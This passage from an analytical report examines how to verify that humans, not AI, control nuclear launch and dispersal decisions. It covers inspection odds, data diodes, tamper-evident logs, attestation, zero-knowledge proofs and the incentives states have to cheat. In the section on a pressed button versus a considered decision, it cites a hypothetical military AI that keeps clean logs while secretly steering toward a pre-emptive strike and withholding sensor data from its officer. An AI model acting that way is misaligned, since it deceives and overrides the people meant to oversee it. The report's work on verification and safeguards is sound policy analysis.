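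The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counts 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications between February 2011 and 2020. The United States and Russia halted inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The inspections ended almost six years before the treaty did, although nothing was wrong with the method.

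New START ran for ten years and could be extended by no more than five, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The parties used the extension in 2021. Russia offered to keep the limits for another year if Washington did the same, and says it got no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, which draws on Russian state media. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman as saying that negotiating a replacement would take a long time and much expert work.

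Negotiators of a rule on AI therefore have no working American-Russian inspection system to extend. They would have to create one for command sites, which are more sensitive than missile bases, when neither country currently inspects even the other's bases.

### Doctrine and reports on AI use

The easiest evidence to obtain is what governments publish about themselves. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, collects such statements. They let outsiders notice when a later law, budget or general's testimony contradicts what a government has said. A published text can also count against a government, as North Korea's law on automatic retaliation does. But a reassuring text verifies nothing on its own, because secret orders may differ from it. Published evidence is also uneven across countries. Analysts can study a redacted copy of US Strategic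 Command's rules on warning, but nothing comparable is available for China or North Korea.

Regular reports on AI use would add detail that is almost entirely missing now. Lin writes that outsiders do not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. Official answers give little detail. Su and colleagues report that when a member of the House of Lords asked about the subject in 2025, the British defence ministry replied that research on the risks of AI "in sensitive applications is underway". They suggest that nuclear-armed states issue national declarations on how they intend to integrate AI.

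Such reports need not cover every system in equal detail. At a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025), speakers considered logistics and predictive maintenance low-risk. They worried more about outputs that nobody can validate before a rapid decision than about outputs that people can check without time pressure. A report could therefore cover maintenance software in one line. For each system that works under time pressure, it could state what the system does, who checks its output, how long that person has and whether the output can set military forces in motion. These details would reveal little to a rival about how well the system performs.

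A report of this kind is a confidence-building measure, because the government that writes it decides what to include. Others can use it to help verify something only when they can compare it with evidence the government does not control, such as a contractor's job advertisement for engineers to build a system the report leaves out.

### Fail-safe reviews with shared summaries

In 2022, the United States conducted a fail-safe review of its nuclear safeguards. Su and colleagues cite this review and want any future one to cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security. The participants in the Rome meeting also asked nuclear-armed states to conduct such reviews.

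No government will hand over a full review, because it would show others how to attack the system. In a summary, the government could still list the functions examined, say whether the reviewers were independent of the operators, count the faults by type and give the date by which it expects to fix them. A rival could not tell whether the review was thorough or the summary honest, so this too builds confidence without verifying compliance.

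The case for doing reviews anyway is that they don't depend much on trust. A state that hides a faulty warning program from its own reviewers mainly endangers itself, since it could start a war by mistake, whereas secretly keeping extra missiles may give it an advantage over its rivals. So governments have a reason to review their programs honestly even if nobody else does, and the shared summary is an added benefit. That reason is weaker for a government that wants automated dispersal and believes the program works properly.

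### Exercises, staffing and training records

The United States already tests its nuclear command system on a known schedule. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* lists an annual missile launch through the airborne control system and simulated Minuteman launches twice a year. The performance data remain classified, but foreign observers could attend part of such an exercise and watch what people do without receiving those data.

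Observers would learn more from a drill in which the officer refuses to approve a movement, or doesn't answer, than from an ordinary one. In an ordinary drill, they would see the officer approve the movement and the launchers leave, but they would see the same thing if the officer's button were connected to nothing. When the officer withholds approval, they can watch whether the launchers stay where they are. The host could still prepare a special mode for the visit, so an observed exercise verifies that the system *can* wait for a person, but not whether it does so on other days.

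The European Leadership Network commentary on the Rome Declaration offers the Vienna Document as a model. It requires European and North American states to exchange military information, give notice of large conventional exercises, and invite observers once an exercise reaches 13,000 troops. Before their Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, and several NATO governments suspected the real number was far higher. A threshold for exercises "involving AI" would be even easier to evade, because the host could relabel the software instead of hiding soldiers.

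Staffing is harder to fake over a long period. Keeping one officer at a post at all times means covering 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave and training. A state with 20 sites and one approving officer on duty at each would need at least 84 qualified people, or 168 people under a two-person rule. If its roster listed only 30, many shifts would have no approving officer.

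The United States already keeps suitable records. Lin describes its Personnel Reliability Program, which certifies people for nuclear duties, including command and control, and evaluates them continuously. The individual files contain medical and financial details that no government would share, but a government could share totals by site. Even accurate totals would verify only that qualified people were present, not whether they considered each recommendation carefully or approved it within seconds.

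Training records could help show whether officers meaningfully review a machine's warnings before approving them. Instructors could plant false alarms in drills and record how often officers rejected them and how long they took. If officers at a site approved all 40 planted false alarms, the state would formally have human approval, but it would provide very little protection against errors. Because the state would supply its own figures, outsiders would want observers at some of the drills. The records would probably be most valuable to the armed force that keeps them, because people readily come to trust a machine that is nearly always right.

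### Incident notices and hotlines

Hotlines build confidence. Su and colleagues suggest bilateral hotlines for AI-related operations, particularly between India and Pakistan, and note that Russia and the United States set up a link for cyber incidents in 2013. The European Leadership Network commentary recommends that governments test their lines regularly, which would at least show that someone answers.

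A notice that a program has misbehaved can also help with verification if the other side has its own evidence of the incident. Suppose state B's satellites photograph state A's launchers on the road. An agreement could require A to explain any unannounced dispersal that B observed and to produce the approval record for that event in a confidential meeting. New START had a joint commission for questions of this kind. A could forge the record, but it would not know what else B had seen or intercepted.

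Su and colleagues go further and suggest arms control that regulates behaviour instead of capabilities. Their model is the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. A captain can see without an inspector's help whether another ship is manoeuvring dangerously. A nuclear version might forbid each side to disperse its launchers while the other's announced test missile is in flight. Satellites might detect a breach, regardless of whether an officer or a program had given the order.

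This would avoid the hardest question in verification, but an attacker could announce a test as cover for an attack. A's planners would have to accept leaving their launchers in place for up to half an hour on B's word that the rocket was harmless. They might agree if the rule covered only a single missile on a declared path, since one missile could hardly destroy a dispersible force.

### Twenty sites and two forbidden links

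Suppose a treaty forbids any link between warning software and the network that carries movement orders. A state declares 20 command sites, two of which have a forbidden link that the other party doesn't know about. Inspectors choose five sites at random.

The chance that they miss the first bad site is 15 in 20, because 15 sites go unvisited. If they miss it, 14 of the other 19 sites are also unvisited, so the chance that they miss the second as well is 14 in 19. The probability of finding at least one link is therefore

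1 − (15 × 14)/(20 × 19) ≈ 45%.

Ten inspections would find a link with a probability of 1 − (10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or about 76%. To get above 95%, inspectors would have to visit 16 of the 20 sites. They could also visit five sites every year, chosen afresh at random each time. If the links stayed where they were, this would find one within three years with a probability of about 83%.

These figures assume that the list of sites is complete, that the inspectors choose freely and that they recognise a forbidden link whenever they enter a site that has one. Above all, they assume that nobody can remove the links before the inspectors arrive. The results get worse quickly when an assumption fails:

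| Situation | Five inspections | Ten inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 45% | 76% |
| Inspectors recognise a link only half the time | 24% | 44% |
| One of the two links is at an undeclared site | 25% | 50% |
| Operators remove the links first | 0% | 0% |

A 45% chance of discovery may be enough to deter a government, depending on the consequences of being caught. The last row shows the serious problem. New START's inspectors could rely on a freeze on movements because a missile is heavy and a satellite might detect its removal, but a technician can unplug a cable before inspectors arrive and plug it in again after they leave.

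Inspectors of civil nuclear plants put tamper-evident seals on equipment and leave cameras running, then check both on the next visit. Seals on the unused ports of a warning computer would show whether anyone had connected something since the last visit, making it harder for the host to hide a link by removing it before an inspection. But the host would have to leave a rival's seals in its command bunker for months, and would want to take each one apart first to check that it contained nothing else.

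## Checking software and hardware

Inspectors can't tell what a computer's software does from a seal on its port. In arms control, they have usually had something physical to measure. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked similar from outside, so they used a detector to measure neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that there is no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

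Most technical proposals therefore involve checking something near the software, such as a cable, a lock, a record or a number calculated from the program's files. Press accounts of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 mentioned several of these. Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, described one-way "data diodes", "analog fuses", mechanical two-key authorisation and cutting launch systems off from networks that run AI. It cited the South China Morning Post for the talks between Russia, China and the United States, but named no document, official or engineer behind the technical ideas. The site's Portuguese version, *Rússia, China e EUA discutem controle humano sobre armas nucleares*, attributed the discussion of verification to unnamed diplomats and engineers. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* retold the same South China Morning Post report but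 mentioned no technical methods.

None of these accounts traces back to a first-hand source, so the list is weak evidence of what any government was proposing. But engineers already use most of the methods for other purposes.

### Physical separation

To show that no AI can reach its launch and movement systems, a state would supply wiring plans and let inspectors follow the cables to see which machines are connected. The inspectors would not see software or messages, but they would learn the layout of the site, which is a serious drawback for a command post.

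Separation can fail even if no cable connects the networks. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably spread on USB drives to computers with no internet connection. A small radio transmitter could also link the networks. Even if the networks are completely separate, an officer could read the software's recommendation on one screen and retype it at another terminal, in which case the order in effect comes from the software.

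### One-way links

Some data usually has to cross the gap. A common type of data diode has only a light transmitter on one side and only a light receiver on the other, so data can't travel back. American nuclear power plants use such devices to send readings out of their control networks without letting anyone in. Under a treaty, the state would supply several identical diodes, and inspectors would choose one to install and others to take apart. This would show them which way data can flow without revealing the data.

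Pravda.Ru describes diodes that carry intelligence into command centres, with mandatory human operators. A diode pointing that way would keep secrets from leaking out, but it would still let in a false alarm or even a movement order. A rule against automated signalling needs a diode pointing the other way, from the forces to the AI. The warning software could then receive data on which launchers were ready but could not send them anything. Like physical separation, this fails if someone runs a second cable around the device.

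### Two-person mechanical authorisation

In an American Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to turn both. A state could put a similar lock on the circuit that carries movement orders. It would give inspectors the circuit diagram and demonstrate the lock, and they could ask to see it tried with one key missing. This would show them that the circuit stays open, blocking the order, without both keys. The demonstration could use a test message, so codes and real orders would stay secret.

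A wire behind the panel could bypass the lock, or one officer could hold both keys. Inspectors might find the wire if the host let them open the panel. Pravda.Ru does not explain its "analog fuses", but they are presumably breakers that cut a circuit and cannot be reset by software. A wire could bypass these too.

In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former American nuclear planner calls for dual control "where the harm is irreversible". That standard covers a launch but arguably not the dispersal of missile launchers, which can drive back to their garrison. A treaty on signalling would have to require dual control for reversible acts too, and armed forces would resist that more than a rule limited to irreversible ones.

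### Software fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a number of fixed length calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, or to recover an unknown program from its fingerprint.

The state would give inspectors a fingerprint of its software at the first inspection and let them recalculate it later. This would show whether the files had changed without revealing the code. If a short file, such as a settings file, has only a few possible values, an inspector could fingerprint each possibility and see which one matches, so the state should mix in a long random number before computing the fingerprint.

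Matching fingerprints show only that the software is the same as before. If the first version contained a hidden instruction to move launchers, so would every later version that matched it. The fingerprint also covers only the files that went into it. If a program requires two sensors to agree before it raises an alarm, but that number is stored in a separate settings file, an operator could change it to one without affecting the program's fingerprint. Someone could also rig a machine to display the old fingerprint while running new software.

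Legitimate software changes also produce mismatches. A state that installed a security update every month would have to explain twelve a year, and might start delaying updates that its command system needed.

### Approval logs

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. The state would send the newest fingerprint to the other side at fixed times, perhaps hourly, and open individual entries on request. The other side would learn that nobody had changed, removed or inserted an entry since the last fingerprint was sent, while unopened entries would stay secret. Fixed times matter because sending extra fingerprints on a busy night would reveal that it was busy.

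Periodic deposits improve on a record that the state produces only when asked, because a forger would have to insert a false approval before the next deposit.

But the log also preserves false entries. Software could write "approved by the duty officer" when no officer had approved anything. To prevent this, each officer could have a card that signs approvals after the officer enters a code, though that would not help if the card stayed in the reader all night. Operators could also leave a movement out of the log, and the other side would notice only if it had seen the launchers move.

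Attackers could also target the recording equipment. Johnson, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, concluded that tamper-evident seals and standard encryption or authentication do not reliably protect monitoring data on civil nuclear material. They were especially worried about physical and electronic break-ins, and proposed a one-time cipher instead. If a device erases each key after using it, an intruder cannot convincingly rewrite entries made before the break-in, but can still falsify everything recorded afterward.

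### Secure hardware

In a process called attestation, some processors calculate a fingerprint of the software as it loads and sign the result with a key held in the chip. Because the chip makes the calculation, a dishonest program could not simply display an old fingerprint. The state would supply a machine with such a chip, along with the chip's signed statements. Inspectors would learn from these which program had loaded, while its code and data stayed encrypted.

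*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that the research group FAR.AI co-hosted in May, describes this method's assumptions. Its users have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and the way they manage the keys. Current versions also give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and in a command bunker the host would have months alone with the chip. According to the summary, such attestations are probably insufficient by themselves when a state controls the building.

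The two sides would also have to agree on whose chip to use. China would be unlikely to install an American processor in a command post, and American inspectors would have little reason to trust a Chinese one. Researchers at the workshop discussed open hardware designs that outsiders could examine more easily, but someone would still have to check that the factory had followed the design. Even a perfect chip could verify only the machine it was installed in, and another computer might be connected to the same launchers.

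### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *now you know* explains the need for such proofs with the example of a teacher who has to read every line of a pupil's working to rule out cheating. Proving that nobody has sabotaged the parts of a nuclear weapon requires similarly thorough checking, but the information to be checked is secret.

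For software, the state would supply a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one program, and then a proof for each result. The proof would show inspectors that this program had produced the result, without revealing how the program works. The most ambitious demonstration so far is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta language model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Preparing the commitment took 39 minutes. Each proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in around 20 seconds.

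Generating FlashProve's proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as ordinary processing. Its paper, formally checked protocol and running code also may not match exactly. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the prototype uses a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched this version's top choices at every position. A treaty inspector might mistake such a mismatch for cheating when the only difference was in the arithmetic.

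Even a flawless proof that the declared program labelled a rocket "not a missile" would not show that the program controlled the launchers or that its sensor data was accurate.

For a rule on signalling, it would be more useful to prove only that an authorised officer signed a given movement order at least ten minutes after the warning appeared. Cryptographers know how to prove such things without revealing who signed or exactly when, but applying this to nuclear command is still theoretical.

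Princeton University describes a project to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning anything about its materials or design. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) sets out building blocks for such inspections. In 2016 the Princeton group tested the approach with neutrons on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. The approach relies on comparing one object with another, so it suits warheads better than a command network that exists in only one copy.

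### Working parts and missing agreements

Each of these methods works in some settings, but there is no public record of a nuclear-armed state letting a rival use any of them to check the software in its command system.

| Method | Existing use or test | What a nuclear treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Classified and industrial networks | A host willing to let rivals trace its cables |
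| One-way link | Nuclear power plants | A device that both sides trust |
| Two keys | Minuteman launch centres | The same lock on movement orders |
| Fingerprint | Routine software distribution | A trusted way to read the files |
| Tamper-evident log | Public logs of website security certificates | Proof that a person made each entry |
| Attestation | Commercial processors and cloud services | A chip that both sides trust |
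| Zero-knowledge proof | One large language model; metal cubes | A proof about orders instead of model replies |

The main things missing are agreement and access. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) says that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although the available technology has also limited it. It advises doing the technical work early, even when an agreement seems unlikely. The Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring underground explosions at each other's test sites, are a good precedent. Two governments could test most of the methods in the table on a mock command post that contained no secrets.

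### One terminal, from declaration to repeat visit

Suppose States A and B, from the invented crisis, have agreed that only a person may order launchers to disperse. B inspects a single signalling node, a terminal used to send launchers out from one of A's garrisons.

1. **Declaration.** A declares the terminal and supplies its wiring plan and the fingerprints of its software and settings. B has to trust that no second terminal or radio can move the same launchers.
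2. **Choice of equipment.** The two sides build ten identical readers that calculate fingerprints and display only "match" or "no match". B picks one for the visit and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If A had secretly altered one reader, B would have a 90% chance of having it among the nine. B has to trust that it would recognise the alteration, and that A hasn't altered all ten in a way B can't detect. A has to trust that the readers do not record its secrets.
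3. **First visit.** Inspectors trace the cables, check the direction of the diode, watch a drill with one key missing, seal the unused ports and confirm the fingerprints. B has to trust that it has found every connection and that the software does what A claims.
4. **Source code.** A can reduce the last problem by letting inspectors read the terminal's code on site. The code could be short, since the terminal only has to pass on orders that people enter. The two sides then turn it into a working program together and compare fingerprints. B has to trust that its inspectors would spot a hidden instruction, and that the computer they used was honest.
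5. **Between visits.** A deposits a log fingerprint every hour. B has to trust that each approval came from an officer and not from someone, or something, using the officer's card.
6. **Challenge.** B's satellite sees launchers leaving at 03:10. A opens one log entry, which records a warning at 02:47 and a signed approval at 03:02. The deposit at 04:00 rules out a forgery made after that hour. B has to trust that the times are right, and that nobody added the approval between 03:10 and 04:00.
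7. **Repeat visit.** Six months later the seals are intact, but one fingerprint has changed. A explains that it installed a security update and shows inspectors the old and new code. B has to trust that nobody opened and replaced a seal, and that the terminal ran the inspected software on the days in between. Attestation could support this last point, if B trusted the chip.

The inspectors only have to establish that A's AI can't reach this terminal. They don't have to understand the AI, and a simple terminal is much easier to examine than a neural network. In a related argument, Townhall's planner favours limits on observable behaviour and prohibited missions over a "fantasy inspection regime for every line of code".

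If every check succeeds, B has good evidence about one terminal, but it would need the same evidence about every other place from which A can move its forces.

### Why monitoring large AI systems helps little

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements focuses instead on large-scale computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of checks on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. The first is security features built into the chips. Two more use external devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and one to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but expect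 that cheats could get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is also fairly optimistic, and describes many agreements as probably verifiable even if states need them very soon. One of the core difficulties it identifies is telling what chips are doing when their owner wants to hide it.

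A program that classifies rocket plumes would fall far below the scale these methods monitor. Take an invented network with 10 million parameters, trained on a billion examples. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per example:

6 × 10⁷ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip could do the job in a minute at full speed, or perhaps a few minutes in practice. Running 5,000 such chips for 90 days would provide about 650 million times as much chip time as that one minute. Power meters at data centres would not register the one-chip job, and a state could run it on a machine that no treaty required it to declare.

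Bigger models can escape this kind of monitoring too. A state could download a model someone else had trained, so it would not need a training cluster. FlashProve's prover handled a 400-billion-parameter model on one AI chip with about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and a machine like that would fit in a command post.

Small size does help with some of the other methods. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current secure hardware usually cannot handle the largest models, which take up several terabytes. A small classifier would avoid that problem, and proofs about its results should take far less computation than proofs about a language model's. But these checks work only on machines the state has declared, whereas monitoring large clusters is attractive mainly because undeclared ones are hard to hide.

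The three layers that rely on people might carry over to nuclear command, because an engineer who knows about a forbidden link can report it whatever the size of the computer. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In nuclear command, few people would know and they would likely be loyal, so both factors favour concealment.

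### A pressed button and a considered decision

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The methods above could do this for the physical act of launching. With a secure lock, a signed log and a trustworthy terminal, a state could give strong evidence that a person pressed the button, but none of these methods can establish that the person exercised judgement.

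Timing records can sometimes show that an officer approved a movement without reading the warning. If a warning screen takes forty seconds to read and the officer approves the movement after three, the officer hasn't read it. An approval after ten minutes proves much less, because the officer may have questioned the warning, waited for orders or assumed that the computer was right. A rule could require a written reason for each approval, but officers could copy an earlier reason or have a language model write a convincing new one.

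Even a careful officer may see only the information a program has selected. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes a hypothetical military AI that keeps secure authentication logs and exchanges the right confirmations with an ally's command system, while its internal reasoning discounts those confirmations and moves towards a pre-emptive strike. Such a system could leave out the one sensor reading that would have made the officer doubt the alarm. The log would then show a genuine approval, even though the officer never saw that reading. Inspectors could partly guard against this by requiring a second display that gets its data directly from the sensors instead of through the AI.

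States could also enforce time for judgement instead of trying to prove that judgement took place. A mechanical time lock, like those on bank vaults, could hold a movement order for fifteen minutes after the keys turn and let either officer cancel it. Inspectors could test the lock with a stopwatch. In the invented crisis, the test rocket would land before the lock released B's bombers, and an officer who noticed could cancel the order. If neither officer did, the bombers would still leave at minute 30. Like any minimum review time, the lock would delay dispersal in a real attack and would be impractical between India and Pakistan.

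## Why states might refuse or break such a rule

A time lock slows a crisis only if a government agrees to install it and does not tamper with it. Some governments might refuse because they believe automation protects them, and others might sign a rule and cheat.

### The case for automated retaliation

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made the best-known Western argument for automation in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving a president too little time to respond. A submarine-launched missile can reach the United States in about 15 minutes, half the time a land-based one takes, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. Stealthy cruise missiles could also destroy parts of the command system before being detected. Deterrence would fail if an enemy believed it could prevent retaliation this way. They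 suggested that the United States might need an AI system "with predetermined response decisions, that detects, decides, and directs strategic forces".

The president would approve a set of responses in advance. The software would then detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the software would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

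Their article is more cautious than its title suggests. They also consider forces that could survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when an attack seems imminent, and missiles placed close enough to put an enemy under the same time pressure. They call AI "no panacea" and think it may be best suited to helping people detect an attack and choose among planned options. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarised the proposal more bluntly as giving AI control over the launch button.

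Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision. This claim is hard to reconcile with Lowther and McGiffin's article, unless a president's advance approval counts as the decision.

The weapons analyst Luke O'Brien replied a month later in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He pointed out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, which gives leaders more time. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades, and the United States always has missile submarines at sea. He also doubted that software could cope with the data in a real crisis, when an opponent feeds false information to sensors and attacks the networks behind them. He preferred mobile command posts, longer flight times for the president's aircraft, or a "letter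 of last resort", which tells a submarine's captain what to do if the government has been destroyed.

O'Brien has the better argument in the case of the United States, because a submarine crew can retaliate long after Washington is destroyed. His argument would weaken if AI made submarines easier to find, a possibility Lin raises. It also barely applies to a state such as North Korea, which has no comparable submarine force.

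A better argument for automated retaliation is that it could let leaders wait, because a president who is sure that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This argument supports a system like Perimeter, which acts only after nuclear explosions, but it counts against a system that acts on warning, which a false alarm like that of 1979 could set off.

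### Threats and hidden systems

Automation might also help a state coerce others. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) compare it to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. The prospect of suicide wouldn't stop a computer from carrying out a nuclear threat, so an opponent may take the threat more seriously.

Their survey in Britain found a modest effect. As Schwartz and Horowitz later summarised it, members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe an automated threat than one under human control. Members of parliament were nine points more willing to back down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Automated threats also had a disadvantage for the state making them, because they made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than an ambiguous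 threat did.

A government may also fear that, if it keeps its promise, a rival will automate in secret. Lowther and McGiffin encourage this fear by claiming that moral doubts do not constrain Russia and China as they do Americans. Schwartz and Horowitz think a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify, so nobody could easily disprove a suspicion of cheating.

But a secret launch system can't deter or frighten an opponent who doesn't know about it. A state that wanted those benefits would have to announce the system, and might even bluff about having one. Governments do not always follow this logic, as the Soviet Union showed by keeping Perimeter secret. But even a rival's hidden system gives a state little reason to build its own. The hidden system already makes accidental war more likely, and a copy would add to that risk.

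### Leaders who want to keep the decision

Schwartz and Horowitz note that political leaders are often unwilling to give up personal control over crucial decisions, and they expect most to avoid automating nuclear use. States might therefore largely keep a narrow ban on machine launch even if no one monitored it, because breaking it would be against their leaders' interests.

The record fits this argument. The Arms Control Association lists at least three US endorsements of human control between October 2022 and November 2024, none of which is known to have changed any US system. States have also held back from weapons without formal agreements, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives neutron bombs as an example. Fujimoto and Benz write that each side may benefit from insisting that its adversary keep people in charge, since a machine without human compassion could be more dangerous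 than a hostile officer.

The argument is weakest where a leader trusts a machine more than his own officers. Schwartz and Horowitz say that claims of automation may be more credible from autocratic regimes known to distrust their armed forces. They also expect automation to tempt a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike or is already losing a conventional war. A ban that is easy to keep in peacetime could become hard to keep in those circumstances. This is the best reason to make it binding beforehand, because a formal public commitment would be harder to abandon. Schwartz and Horowitz also want each party to write the ban into its domestic law.

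### Alerts and advice, where speed pays

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, expected human control of nuclear weapons to be far easier to agree on than limits on conventional autonomous weapons. Its *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024) explains that most armed forces want the advantage of responding faster on the battlefield. A Lawfare article likewise argues that states avoid commitments that could deprive them of a first-mover advantage.

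Speed is an advantage in moving launchers, as it is in conventional warfare. A launcher that leaves its garrison two minutes after a warning is more likely to survive than one that leaves after fifteen. Leaders also guard the decision to move launchers less closely than the decision to fire them. In 1979 the American emergency command aircraft took off before Brzezinski had telephoned the president. A leader would probably want to approve any nuclear threat sent in his name, so a rule on threats may partly enforce itself, but a rule on dispersal probably won't.

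Limits on decision support are even harder to get states to accept, because the leader still makes the decision and may see no loss of control. The Arms Control Association describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to adopt AI for what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". Here a rival's progress does give a state a reason to copy it. If state B's software can find state A's launchers and plan a strike within minutes, A needs to move them sooner.

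A state could also break the rule gradually, without deciding to cheat. Fujimoto and Benz warn that commanders will keep finding AI faster and cheaper than people, until refusing to adopt it looks irresponsible. A fifteen-minute review might shrink to ten minutes after one exercise and to three after another, with a sensible reason given each time.

### When cheating pays

A simple calculation shows how much a rule depends on inspection and punishment. Suppose a state is considering a forbidden link between its warning software and the network that carries movement orders. Let *G* be what it expects to gain from the link, *p* the chance that inspectors find it, and *L* everything the state loses if they do, compared with getting away with it. The state complies if

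*p* × *L* > *G*, or equivalently *L* > *G*/*p*.

The table applies this to the earlier example of two forbidden links among 20 command sites.

| Inspections | Chance of detection | Loss when caught must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sites | 76% | 1.3 times the gain |
| Five sites | 45% | 2.2 times the gain |
| Five sites, inspectors recognise a link half the time | 24% | 4.2 times the gain |
| Any number, operators remove the links first | 0% | No loss is large enough |

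If faster dispersal is worth 10 units to the state, the loss from being caught must exceed about 22 units with five inspections, or 13 with ten, to deter it from breaking the rule. The state will decide using its own estimates of these numbers, and a government confident in its secrecy will assume a lower chance of detection than the inspectors would.

A state that cheats will also choose the method least likely to be detected. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that a verification system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest check. If inspectors would find 76% of forbidden cables but only 10% of hidden radio links, the state will use a radio link. To deter it, the loss from being caught would have to be more than ten times the gain from cheating.

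Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development by two rival powers. In his illustrative example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and an undetected breach is worth 3.2 to the cheater. A detected breach leads to an open race, worth 1.0. Cheating undetected therefore gains a country 0.7 over complying, while getting caught leaves it 2.2 worse off than if it had escaped detection, so a detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, is enough to deter cheating. But that chance deters only governments that weigh the payoffs in this way, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

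Gan also argues that a country would join and accept monitoring only if the benefits of cooperation exceeded the cost of monitoring. In his example, doubling that cost rules out an agreement.

He counts only resources, but for nuclear command the greater harm would come from the secrets inspectors might learn. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see this conflict between showing compliance and protecting security as a main reason arms control fails.

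### Accidents, false accusations and the rival's reply

The calculation leaves out the danger that a forbidden system poses to its owner. Suppose the link brings 10 units of benefit and an accidental nuclear war would do 10,000 units of harm. If the link raises the chance of such a war by 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is also 10 units, which cancels the benefit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the related point that AI agreements in general become more stable as they remove more of the risk of catastrophe. The danger gives a government a reason to comply only if it believes its software could fail, and a ministry that has just paid for a system may not believe that.

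Inspectors can also accuse a state that has kept the rule, for example after a security update changes a software fingerprint. If a compliant state faces a chance *f* of the same punishment, complying becomes less attractive and the condition changes to

(*p* − *f*) × *L* > *G*.

If a compliant state has a 10% chance of being falsely accused, the loss needed to deter cheating rises from 2.2 to about 2.9 times the gain when the chance of detection is 45%, and from 1.3 to 1.5 times when it is 76%. Stricter inspections can therefore weaken deterrence if they also lead to more false accusations.

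The simple condition also treats the loss as fixed, although much of it depends on what the rival does. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that verification does not change the payoffs by itself. It lets the other side discover a breach and respond, and a state considering cheating will judge whether that response is credible. In Gan's example the response is credible, because a country that discovers a breach gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting its own programme and only 0.6 by waiting. But a state that discovers automated dispersal could put itself in more danger by automating its own forces than by doing nothing. If the cheating state knows this, it will expect a smaller loss.

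### Remedies for a breach

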